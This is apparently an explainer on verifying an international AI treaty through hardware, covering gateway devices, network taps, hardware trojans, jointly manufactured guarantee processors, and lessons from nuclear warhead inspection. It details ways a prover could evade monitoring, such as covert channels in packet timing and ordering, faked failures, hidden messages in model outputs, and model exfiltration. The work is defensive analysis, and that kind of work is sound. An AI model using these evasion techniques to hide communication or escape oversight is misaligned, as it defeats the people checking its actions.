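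The prover also has to store the original data for as long as the verifier may challenge it. For the example cluster, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) of data per year, plus 200 petabytes of hashes for the verifier. They deliberately estimate high, assuming that each token comes with about 200 bytes of packaging and gets its own hash, with no compression. Even so, the hard drives for the prover's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

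That estimate excludes backups, which the prover would certainly want because in Cankaya's system, a prover that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the challenge, whatever the reason. Keeping customers' conversations for years might also conflict with privacy law in some countries.

### Messages that could still get out

Re-timing limits covert messages but doesn't eliminate them, because the prover can still vary how many packets it sends in each 10-millisecond window. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in that time, so the packet count can encode about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model out of the building would take more than 130 years.

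The order of the packets could carry far more information, because the prover controls every connection and can interleave them as it likes. Ten packets, one from each of ten connections, can go out in 3.6 million different orders, which is enough to encode almost 22 bits. To prevent this, the warden would fix the number of packets per connection in each window and their order. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which is much slower.

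The prover could also leak data by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, based on published failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3. The prover could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly a kilobit a day, by choosing the token at which an answer breaks off. The verifier can look for suspicious failure rates, and the warden could add fake failures to obscure the signal. Messages hidden in the model's answers can leak much more data. The device cannot remove these messages, and only accurate replay can limit them.

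Administrative traffic is less predictable than chatbot answers. The evaluation environment cannot recompute a temperature reading or the exact time of an event, so the prover could hide messages in them. The treaty would have to restrict how often and in what format such data leave the building. Cankaya guesses that strict rules could reduce the covert capacity of the edge links to the order of 100 bits per second, but stresses that this needs testing against real data-centre traffic.

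Even a very slow channel is enough for some purposes, such as sending out the one-sentence answer to a secret computation that ran for weeks. The prover could also easily send instructions in, because customers' prompts can contain anything and the device does not restrict messages hidden in them. A secretly trained model could even stay inside the data centre until the prover abandoned the treaty. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the device does not directly prevent secret work, and say that other checks on how the accelerators spend their time must cover this gap.

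### Closing every other route

This assumes that the prover's data cannot leave the building any other way. A single unrecorded cable would make the hashes almost worthless as evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

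The verifier has to stop the data centre's owner from secretly communicating with its own machines, whereas data centre security normally protects them from outsiders. Cankaya's plan therefore includes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, since someone could otherwise carry out a hard drive.

Computers also emit radio waves, sound and heat, which a prover could use to send data. Cankaya's survey of published attacks suggests that such channels are slow. One of the fastest uses radio emissions from memory chips, which carry about 1,000 bits per second over three metres in a laboratory and about 100 over seven metres. Sending one chatbot exchange at the higher rate would take minutes. Jammers could reduce the rate further, and filters could block signals on the power lines. However, the surveyed attacks were on ordinary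 computers, and a state that can modify its whole data centre might achieve higher rates.

### Taps at the edge and taps between accelerators

Taps on the east-west links could detect some of the secret work that never leaves the building. *Network Tapping for AI Verification: A Technical Assessment*, by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that develops verification hardware, compares the available technologies. According to Cankaya, it focuses on how taps would affect signal strength, reliability and delay. These effects are manageable at the edge of the building but much more serious between accelerators. Amodo's engineers also advised on *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which compares possible locations for taps.

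| Location | What the traffic contains | Practical coverage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, answers and administrators' commands | All traffic | Secret work can stay inside |
| Storage network | Models and datasets being loaded or saved | Hashes of all traffic | Sudden bursts of data |
| Links between groups of racks | Updates to a model during training, and other intermediate results | Random samples | Enormous volume and weak light signals |
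| Links within a rack | Data shared by neighbouring accelerators | None without a hardware vendor's help | Copper cables |

For a group of 256 Nvidia H100s, Cankaya estimates that answers to customers take up only 0.77 gigabits per second. The group's links to other groups can carry 204,800 gigabits per second, about 266,000 times as much. The low volume at the edge makes it practical for a tap there to intercept, delay and rewrite every packet. Even if the true traffic were 100 times the estimate, the equipment would cost only about 0.01% as much as the data centre. Taps on the links between accelerators would cost between 0.2% and 1.5% as much as the data centre, and they would have to be passive because any delay slows the accelerators.

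A passive splitter also weakens the signal. If it diverts 10% of the light to the tap, the receiver gets only 90%. Single-mode fibre, which data centres use for longer distances, can usually tolerate this loss, but the multimode fibre common on short links often cannot. Cankaya infers from Meta's measurements of its own equipment that the loss would noticeably increase failures across a large data centre, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt an entire training run. Amodo is investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of modern links.

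Recording everything on these links would take an impractical amount of storage, so Cankaya proposes fitting splitters to all of them and examining one at a time. An optical switch would connect a randomly chosen link to the recording equipment without the prover knowing which. Replay could then show whether the captured data came from a declared job. If the equipment records 0.01% of the traffic, it will probably miss any particular transfer. But training repeats similar transfers many thousands of times, and after 30,000 the chance of capturing at least one is about 95%.

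Copper cables are the hardest case. Splitters work only on light, so a tap on a copper link has to read the electrical signal and send it on again. The tap would have to be either a modified switch from a company such as Nvidia or a modified signal repeater from another supplier. The verifier would again need help from hardware vendors, although external modules are meant to reduce that reliance.

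The problem is also growing, as Nvidia's NVL72 already connects 72 accelerators with copper and a planned successor will connect 576. In April 2026, Cankaya judged that one of these larger racks could train what was then a "frontier" model. Google's systems create a similar blind spot, since more than 9,000 of its accelerators can work together without sending data over the links between groups. Taps on the storage network might still reveal that the accelerators had loaded an undeclared model, but not that they were secretly using a declared one.

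Restricting the links may be easier than recording their traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limiting the bandwidth between groups of accelerators affected training and inference differently. This supports the idea of blocking large training runs while permitting inference. Amodo built a prototype bandwidth limiter in 2026, but it does not hash traffic, so it is not evidence that the Secure Gateway Device works.

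### What engineers have tested so far

Nobody has yet validated the complete Secure Gateway Device in practice. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They say the design still needs empirical validation, and they want specialists to try to break it.

The individual parts have a better record. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, an active warden, by reprogramming a commercial network switch, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 tap devices to record and timestamp its traffic. In both cases, however, the owner trusts the equipment, so neither tests whether two hostile states could check each other's devices through splitters. A treaty would probably also need a warden built into the circuits of a configurable chip, so that it has no software to attack. Cankaya reports that nobody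 has made one.

*Fides*, an open-source project, provides a software testbed for a tap that hashes inference traffic. Its documentation summarises Amodo's assessment of the engineering work needed for taps and replay, in which Amodo rated most tasks as not started or not on track.

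## Making the module simple enough for rivals to inspect

Guarantee processors and network taps both contain chips. Each party must decide whether to trust that a chip its rival helped make does only what the design says. Publishing the design is not enough, because the factory might have made something different. The parties could watch the factory at work, but they would also want to check the finished chip, and nobody has a reliable way to check a leading-edge chip.

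### Why a finished chip is hard to check

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Inspectors look for one by grinding or etching the chip to expose its layers, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the photographs with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested this method on chips from four manufacturing generations, with nominal feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team member altered the design files after manufacture, and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

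The team found 37 of the 40 changes, according to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a row of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into a chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. AI accelerators have billions of transistors and much smaller features. The team also photographed only the lowest layers of its chips.

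Better microscopes would solve only part of the problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, combined 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise and still found cells with different functions that looked the same. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. In most pairs the two cells do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

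Dorschel and colleagues then used look-alike cells to put a trojan into the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secrets in protected memory. They tested the design only in simulation. Designers can avoid look-alike cells with little overhead, but this stops only an attacker who is limited to swapping standard cells. A factory working for a hostile state has no such limit, and Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker.

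Such a factory could, for example, change the chip's dopants, which are traces of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, showed that using the wrong type of dopant in parts of an inverter makes it output 1 all the time, while every wire still matches the design. They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The output seemed to have 128 bits of randomness but had only as many as the attacker chose. With 32 bits, an attacker would have to try only about 4 billion keys. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. In a guarantee processor, a trojan like this could expose the keys that protect a whole cluster's traffic.

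Some microscopes can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering an entire chip this way would be costly and difficult.

Photographing a chip's circuitry destroys the chip, so even with a perfect photograph, inspectors have to show that the chips they install are identical to the one they destroyed. X-rays leave the chip intact, but the methods so far either need a particle accelerator or cannot show enough detail. Inspectors can also compare each chip's power use with that of a "golden chip", one they know to be clean, but the standard way to establish that a chip is clean is to take it apart. According to Becker and colleagues, the comparison also typically misses trojans smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. In a chip with a billion transistors, a trojan of nearly 100,000 transistors could go unnoticed.

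Destroying a random sample still provides some assurance. If 1% of the chips in a large batch contain a trojan that the microscope can reveal, examining 300 chips will find at least one about 95% of the time. This helps against a prover that needs many corrupted modules to hide a large training run, but much less against a spy, who might need only one in the right place.

### Parts that inspectors can check

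The easiest parts to check have no logic. Cankaya argues that inspectors can check the glass splitters in a network tap under a microscope. If a thorough check would destroy a splitter, the parties can make the splitters replaceable during operation and let either side remove one without warning for laboratory testing. One-way links can be almost as simple, with a laser but no light detector at the sending end and a detector but no laser at the receiving end.

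The next step up is fixed-function logic, a circuit that does one job and cannot load software, so hackers have no program to replace. Cankaya suggests a tap that reads only the delivery information on each packet and hashes the contents without interpreting them. Because this tap cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins, the evaluation environment has to be more complicated so that it can check the prover's index of the files later.

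A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne see several advantages for inspectors. Anyone can audit the published configuration, and the chip's regular, repeating structure could make physical anomalies easier to spot. Many trojans are also impractical, because engineers can arrange the same logic in many ways and the factory cannot predict which part of the chip will do which job. The factory could still tamper with the circuits that load the configuration.

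Chips with large features are easier to photograph. Puschner and colleagues found every change on their chips of 40 nanometres and above. But large features do not guarantee detection, because some cells on the 90-nanometre chip looked alike and someone could alter a chip's doping.

For small programs and circuits, engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input. As of 2019, the only processors secured this way were simple and slow, according to Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*. A proof covers only the design, so inspectors still need evidence that the factory followed it.

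### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on a very similar problem since the late 1980s. A state that dismantles warheads may want to prove that they are real, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal how it builds them. Researchers developed information barriers, devices that analyse the measurements internally and show only "pass" or "fail". The host, like the prover in an AI treaty, fears that the device will leak secrets. The inspector, like the verifier, fears a hidden switch that produces a false "pass".

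The devices use one of two methods. The attribute method tests for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The template method compares the warhead's radiation with that of a trusted warhead, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from deployed missiles. The template method can use simpler detectors and takes minutes rather than hours, but someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

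*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main devices and describes IBX II, which the two built at Princeton University.

| Device | What it computed | What made it easier to check | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory | Agreed attributes, from gamma rays | Custom software with no general-purpose operating system | Commercial hardware digitised the measurements |
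| AMS/IB, for talks between the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Six attributes, from gamma rays and neutrons | Separate computers for collecting and combining data | Five computers, with commercial operating systems |
| TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories | Match between gamma rays and a template | Two separate computers in a tamper-proof enclosure | Complex processors, and in early versions a commercial analyser outside the enclosure |
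| UK–Norway device | Ratio of two types of plutonium | Published software and circuit diagrams, and a simple 8-bit processor | A modern commercial chip that could contain a trojan |
| IBX II | Match between gamma rays and a template | A 1970s processor that outsiders have mapped completely | Whether the installed chip is a genuine original |

Kütt and Glaser conclude that no device ever satisfied both sides. The host had to be willing to use it on secret items, and the inspector had to have high confidence in the result, which might mean examining the device afterwards. Most project teams praised simplicity, but few achieved it; one later device, for example, ran Windows XP.

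IBX II was an attempt to take simplicity seriously. It runs on an Apple IIe home computer with a MOS 6502 processor, which has 4,237 transistors. The detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and the computer sorts them by energy into 12 bands. It then compares the count in each band, M_i, with the template's count, T_i:

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i

A low total means the item matches the template. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. A threshold of 100 clearly separated the two groups. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes. The tests used laboratory sources rather than warheads, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate the threshold.

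The 6502 processor's age is one reason to trust it, because engineers in the 1970s are very unlikely to have hidden a trojan that could defeat an inspection device nobody had yet imagined. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. But a company still makes 6502s today, so an inspector would have to confirm that the installed chip is old or matches the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine X-ray microscopy and ways of dating the components, but had done neither. The add-on cards that connect the detector would also need checking.

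Other researchers have tried to avoid trusted electronics altogether. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, developed a passive sensor whose material itself produces data that are hard to fake. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes placing a filter of unknown composition in the neutron beam, so that inspectors measure only the warhead and filter combined, and secret information never enters a computer. Like the glass splitters in a network tap, these methods replace electronics with physical parts that inspectors can understand.

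AI verification needs far more computing power than a warhead test. A 100-gigabit network link delivers 12,500 bytes in each clock cycle of a 1-megahertz 6502 processor. A warhead test also checks the same narrow property every time, while the rules on AI might change every year.

### Letting a small device check a fast one

One way around this is to let fast, untrusted hardware do the work and have a simpler device check the results. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype of this called TrustGuard. A small chip, the Sentry, sits between an ordinary processor and all its external connections. The processor runs a program and sends the Sentry the result of each step. The Sentry repeats each step to check the result, checks that nobody has altered the stored data, and releases the output only if both checks pass.

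Checking can be simpler than computing because the checker already has the proposed answers. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. The processor must finish adding before it can start doubling. The Sentry receives the claimed sum, so it can check both steps at once. If the sum is wrong, the first check fails. The Sentry therefore needs none of the elaborate circuits that processors use to predict and reorder their work.

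The Sentry prototype was written in 3,543 lines of hardware description, the code engineers use to generate a circuit. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 7,270 lines for a simple processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three faster ones. In simulations, a Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed slowed programs by about 15%, and the system used 41% more energy.

TrustGuard would not work on an AI accelerator as it stands. The prototype checks a single-core processor, and Zhang and colleagues say that giving every core its own Sentry would require infeasible amounts of bandwidth. An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units. The processor also has to report its results in a special format, so its designer would have to cooperate. The design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the Sentry, and it does not stop covert channels. Rival states would have to solve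 both problems separately.

Freivalds' algorithm checks matrix multiplication, the accelerator's main job, with far less computation than repeating it. To check a claim that A × B = C, the checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a trillion multiplications by the usual method, and the check takes about 300 million. Accelerators round their results, so the checker would have to accept small differences, and a cheater might try to hide changes within that margin.

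### The instructor and the executor

In Cankaya's evaluation environment, the verifier has to replay the prover's AI workloads, which requires a fast accelerator. Cankaya proposes dividing the job between a minimal trusted device (the instructor) and an off-the-shelf accelerator (the executor).

1. The instructor receives the inputs that the prover declared and the output that the prover claims they produced.
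2. It sends the inputs to the executor but withholds the claimed output.
3. The executor runs the computation and returns its result.
4. The instructor compares this result with the claim.

The executor should not receive the claimed output, because it might secretly work for the prover. If it had the claim, it could return a matching answer. Without the claim, it has to do the computation correctly to match an honest one, and it lacks the information needed to match a false one.

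The instructor only has to do simple tasks, such as comparing bits and checking that both parties have signed a program before it runs. Cankaya expects the instructor might need a custom FPGA. Comparing bits works only if the replay reproduces the output exactly, but different accelerators often round slightly differently. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that fixes the order of arithmetic operations and has produced identical results on several Nvidia GPUs.

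The prover supplies the inputs, so it could also hide the false output inside them for a corrupted executor to find. It would first have to corrupt the verifier's accelerator, which is harder if the verifier chooses the supplier. China would have particular reason to worry about this attack if it replayed American workloads on American chips. Running the same replay on accelerators from unrelated suppliers would make the attack harder still.

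### Simplicity, speed and adaptability

A simple device is easier to inspect but can do less, and if a device can be updated when the rules change, attackers may be able to alter it too. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes this trade-off for roots of trust, the components at the base of a computer's security. Those in hardware are harder to tamper with but difficult to repair, while those in firmware are easier to update and to compromise. He recommends keeping roots of trust as small and simple as possible.

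The guarantee processor is at the ambitious end of this range because it has to run general-purpose programs, handle encryption, keep accurate time and accept authorised updates. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so a processor able to redo the work of one of its 192 computing units might need about a billion, or 250,000 times as many as a 6502. Much of the processor would consist of repeated arithmetic circuits, which might be easier to inspect than one-off logic, but it would still be far more complex than anything warhead inspectors managed to agree on.

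| Design | What inspectors have to examine | Speed | How it adapts to new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBX II | 4,237 transistors, 4,000 bytes of software and the add-on cards | 1 megahertz | Small new programs |
| Fixed-function tap | A hashing circuit with no software | Full speed of the network link | The tap stays the same, and later analysis changes |
| Guarantee processor | Perhaps a billion transistors, plus firmware | About 1/192 of a Blackwell chip | Signed updates |
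| Instructor and executor | The small instructor | An ordinary accelerator's speed | New checking programs, even for old records |

### Can rivals share a trusted processor?

Petrie and Aarne think that both sides could trust an open guarantee processor. Publishing its design would not give away an accelerator company's trade secrets, and outsiders could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Each module could also contain three processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result, so a trojan in one of them could not approve a violation by itself. They acknowledge that using more manufacturers also increases the risk that one corrupted processor could sabotage the accelerator.

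Cankaya thinks this is the wrong goal for general-purpose processors. In his plan, each party uses its own chips and never trusts a digital chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. He argues that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronic systems. His plan suits the United States and China better than countries without advanced chip factories, which would have to rely on an ally.

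The nuclear record favours Cankaya, but it is an imperfect test of Petrie and Aarne's proposal. Most of the failed devices used commercial processors and proprietary parts, and none used an open chip that both sides had designed for the purpose. However, those devices had to do much less than a guarantee processor would.

The disagreement is partly about what the module is for. If it only has to expose violations, the parties can compare results afterwards and investigate any mismatch. But if it has to stop a forbidden training run, something must decide on the spot, and both parties must accept the decision. The instructor and executor split could help here too. A small guarantee processor could choose which results to recheck and compare the answers, while a fast untrusted chip did the arithmetic. Inspectors would have much less to examine, although the processor would still need trustworthy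 encryption and updates.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a compromise in which each data centre would have narrow-purpose verification hardware, while complex, confidential checks would run in one separate data centre that the parties verify jointly. Both sides would still need to trust the computers there, but they could concentrate their most expensive inspections on that site. Harack and colleagues think such a scheme could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

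## How rival parties could design and manufacture a module together

Because inspectors cannot reliably find a backdoor in a finished chip, rivals also need confidence in how the module was designed and manufactured. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body organise both stages. The body would probably start with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology, then develop a permanent one. The paper describes several ways to organise the work, which differ in whom each side has to trust and who gains the power to switch off the machines.

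### Adapting an open design

Existing commercial security chips would be the quickest starting point, but Aarne and Petrie expect them to be inadequate. The chips' designers usually plan for attackers weaker than states and rush to release products before competitors do. They also often tie the security functions so closely to their own processors that other manufacturers could not copy those functions separately.

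Aarne and Petrie prefer non-profit, open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are designs for roots of trust, and seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel. Such projects have little money, but governments could easily give them more.

With an open design, neither side has to take the designers' word for what it contains, but each must trust its own experts to notice a weakness that someone planted in plain view. Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers, shows how hard this can be. It used two published constants whose origin nobody had properly explained, and cryptographers showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, planted the weakness.

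International reviewers could demand a reason for every choice in an existing design. If they disagree about a part, engineers can replace it before production, so the dispute causes a delay but does not stop a working machine.

### Designing a new module together

A highly suspicious state might reject any design it did not help create. To address this, engineers from both blocs could design the module together from scratch, justifying each choice to one another. If the engineers proposing a feature cannot explain why it is better than the alternatives, the other side can assume a hidden motive and refuse it.

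Aarne and Petrie think this approach suits the enclosure best. Engineers can check software and processor logic that someone else designed, sometimes with formal proofs. The science of physical defences is less established, and existing defences may be too weak to keep out a state.

Each side now has to trust that its own engineers are about as skilled as its rival's. A dishonest participant could argue for a feature with a flaw that only it knows how to exploit. It could also raise endless objections, since the design is finished only when every major participant accepts it.

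### Two processors that must agree

If the blocs cannot work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if a comparator found that their outputs differed.

If bloc A hides a backdoor in its processor that approves a forbidden training run, bloc B's processor still refuses the run. The outputs differ, so the run cannot go ahead. Neither bloc has to trust the other's chip, and other countries can trust the pair as long as they believe the blocs will not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the added overhead would be tolerable, for example if the total rose from 5% to 10%.

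The same rule lets each bloc shut down the other's machines. Bloc B could design its processor to give a wrong answer on a certain date or when a particular pattern appears in its input. The accelerators would stop, and nobody could tell from the mismatch alone which processor was wrong. A Chinese official who feared a kill switch in the H20 would fear something similar in this module, although American data centres would now be equally exposed.

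Making the outputs of two honest processors match bit for bit is also difficult. Each guarantee processor generates random session keys and picks random results to recheck, so the outputs would constantly differ unless both processors used the same random numbers. The coin-flip protocol proposed for network taps could supply these numbers. Aarne and Petrie do not cover such details. Comparing outputs also cannot catch an error in the shared specification, because both processors would reproduce it.

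A module that only certifies claims could work without the comparator. Each processor would sign its own certificate, and the verifier would accept a claim only with both signatures. A dishonest processor could withhold its signature but could not stop the accelerator.

### Adding a third vote

Petrie and Aarne earlier suggested using three processors that vote, which would leave no single party with an off switch. The table compares the options, assuming that 1% of processors fail at random each year and are not replaced that year.

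| | One processor | Two that must match | Two votes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt processors needed to approve a violation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupt processors needed to stop the machine | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Accidental stops per year among 100,000 modules | 1,000 | About 2,000 | About 30 |

If each processor has an independent 1% chance of failing, a machine that needs two working processors has about a 2% chance of stopping (1 − 0.99²). With three processors, the machine stops only if at least two fail, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. If one processor's output differs from that of the other two, the machine uses the majority output, and technicians can identify and replace the processor that differed.

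The difficulty is finding a neutral manufacturer for the third processor that both blocs trust to resist bribery, threats and hacking by their rival. If an ally of bloc A makes it, bloc A effectively has two votes and can approve its own violations or stop bloc B's machines. Without such a manufacturer, matching is the safer way to enforce the rules, provided both blocs can accept that their rival might shut them down. Voting also protects only the processors' answers, so a corrupt processor on the same circuit board might still find a way to jam the others.

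### Enclosures from both blocs

Anyone who can rewire the comparator can make it ignore a mismatch, so the comparator needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Bloc A may know a secret way through its own enclosure, but it would still have to get through bloc B's.

The blocs would have to decide in advance what happens if only one enclosure reports tampering. If either alarm disables the device, each bloc can disable it by faking an alarm. If both alarms are required, one bloc can silence its own and then break through the other's enclosure without disabling the device. Whoever fits the outer enclosure also has the last chance to interfere with the inner one, so both blocs would want to watch the assembly.

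Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Bloc A would want the enclosures around bloc B's chips to be strong, because bloc B is the party most likely to attack them. Bloc B would have to trust that they contain no hidden transmitter or means of sabotage. Aarne and Petrie think bloc B could address many of these concerns by denying bloc A the access it would need to exploit a backdoor. Denying access would not stop sabotage that needs no further access, such as a circuit that disables the chip on a set date. But bloc A might hesitate to use such sabotage, because its own chips would be inside bloc B's enclosures.

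With only one enclosure, the blocs have no second alarm to check the first against. If the alarm signals tampering, bloc B has to accept the alarm as real or persuade bloc A that it is false.

Aarne and Petrie reject a swap in which each bloc builds the guarantee processors for the other's chips. Some versions of flexHEG use operating licences, which are time-limited permissions that a chip needs to keep running. If bloc A built the processors for bloc B's chips, it could deliberately put a flaw in the licensing system that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

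### Following a module through the factory

The parties also need to check that the factory makes the module they designed. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined possible attacks from design through manufacturing and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend defence in depth, meaning several kinds of check, so that one can catch what another misses. The strictest checks would go to the chips that would do the most harm if compromised, presumably including guarantee processors. Because the industry is opaque, the paper also suggests neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect privacy.

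Aarne and Petrie describe how such checks could work for a guarantee processor:

1. The factory's machines are locked to the approved design where possible. Making anything else requires authorisation from a representative of the international body.
2. Cameras record the work, and one representative of each major bloc is always on site. The factory restricts entry and checks its staff for links to intelligence agencies.
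3. A party other than the manufacturer tests every processor. A random draw decides which testing facility receives each one, so a corrupt factory cannot choose a friendly tester.
4. The parts travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
5. Inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. They feed these devices unusual inputs, check that tampering triggers the self-disablement mechanism and photograph the chips in detail.
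6. Customers receive devices at random, so an attacker cannot arrange to buy a compromised batch. Security researchers can also obtain random devices to attack.

Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the whole procedure and rewarding teams, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to defeat it. The most dangerous attackers are the participating states, which would know how the procedure works anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep independent critics from examining it.

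To corrupt production, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, put the backdoor into particular batches, rig the draw that assigns those batches to testers, and then hope the final sample misses them. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips.

That may be too optimistic, because one trojan could defeat several checks at once. Testing and ordinary photography could both miss a change like the one Becker and colleagues made to a random number generator, so only the locked machines and the observers would be left to prevent it. The locks also depend on software that the toolmaker probably wrote, so both blocs might have to trust another vendor.

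### What a sample of 1 in 1,000 can catch

According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), inspectors usually reserve the slowest and most expensive tests for small samples, high-risk batches and parts that already look suspicious.

Aarne and Petrie give the example of an attacker who slips 1,000 compromised devices into production. If each device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

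(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give this figure in a footnote but mislabel its formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as the probability of sampling none.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every compromised device they sample. Aarne and Petrie also suggest saving money by photographing only some of the sampled devices. If only a photograph would reveal the backdoor and inspectors photograph a tenth of the sample, the effective rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

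| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |

How much protection sampling gives depends on the attacker's goal. Evading rules on training would take many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one. Sampling is almost useless against such a theft.

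Random allocation makes sampling more effective against large-scale cheating. Suppose a state needs 1,000 compromised devices in its own data centres but receives only a tenth of all devices produced. It would have to compromise about 10,000, and a random sample of 1 in 1,000 devices would almost certainly catch at least one. If the state received half the output, it would need to compromise only about 2,000, and the chance of catching at least one would be 86%.

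### Britain and Norway's joint device

Two nuclear projects show how joint design has worked. In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing the information barrier described earlier, which uses a simple 8-bit processor. They agreed on one design, and each country built a prototype. Because the device shows only a green or red light, the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls joint design essential for both sides to have confidence in the result.

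The device consists of replaceable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and can then check for alterations. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, which reduced the risk of revealing real weapons secrets. But the host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility, and the inspectors did not authenticate it, even though authentication would be the most important step between rivals.

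The engineers later adapted the device to measure plutonium. They wrote two versions of its software to see which was easier to authenticate, one in Ada, a high-level programming language, and one in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. Ada is easier for people to read, but inspectors also have to trust the compiler that translates it.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), written after eight years of work by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in real inspections. It recommends joint design but warns that the risks authentication has to address depend on the inspection procedures. Engineers who standardise an AI module before governments agree on those procedures may have to redesign it.

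### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, is closer to the AI case than cooperation between allies such as Britain and Norway, because it involved two rivals, the United States and Russia, as well as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It aimed to let the agency verify plutonium from weapons without learning secrets.

In December 1997, experts from all three began work on measuring equipment, which led to a device called AVNG. By 2001 they had provisionally agreed on its specifications, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). The specifications called for minimal software, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and no hard drives.

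AVNG has an open mode and a secure mode. In open mode, inspectors measure unclassified samples and see all the data. In secure mode, they see only yes or no answers. The measuring equipment receives no signal of which mode is on. This makes it harder to hide a program that works properly during tests and falsifies the results for classified items, although such a program might still recognise an item from its radiation.

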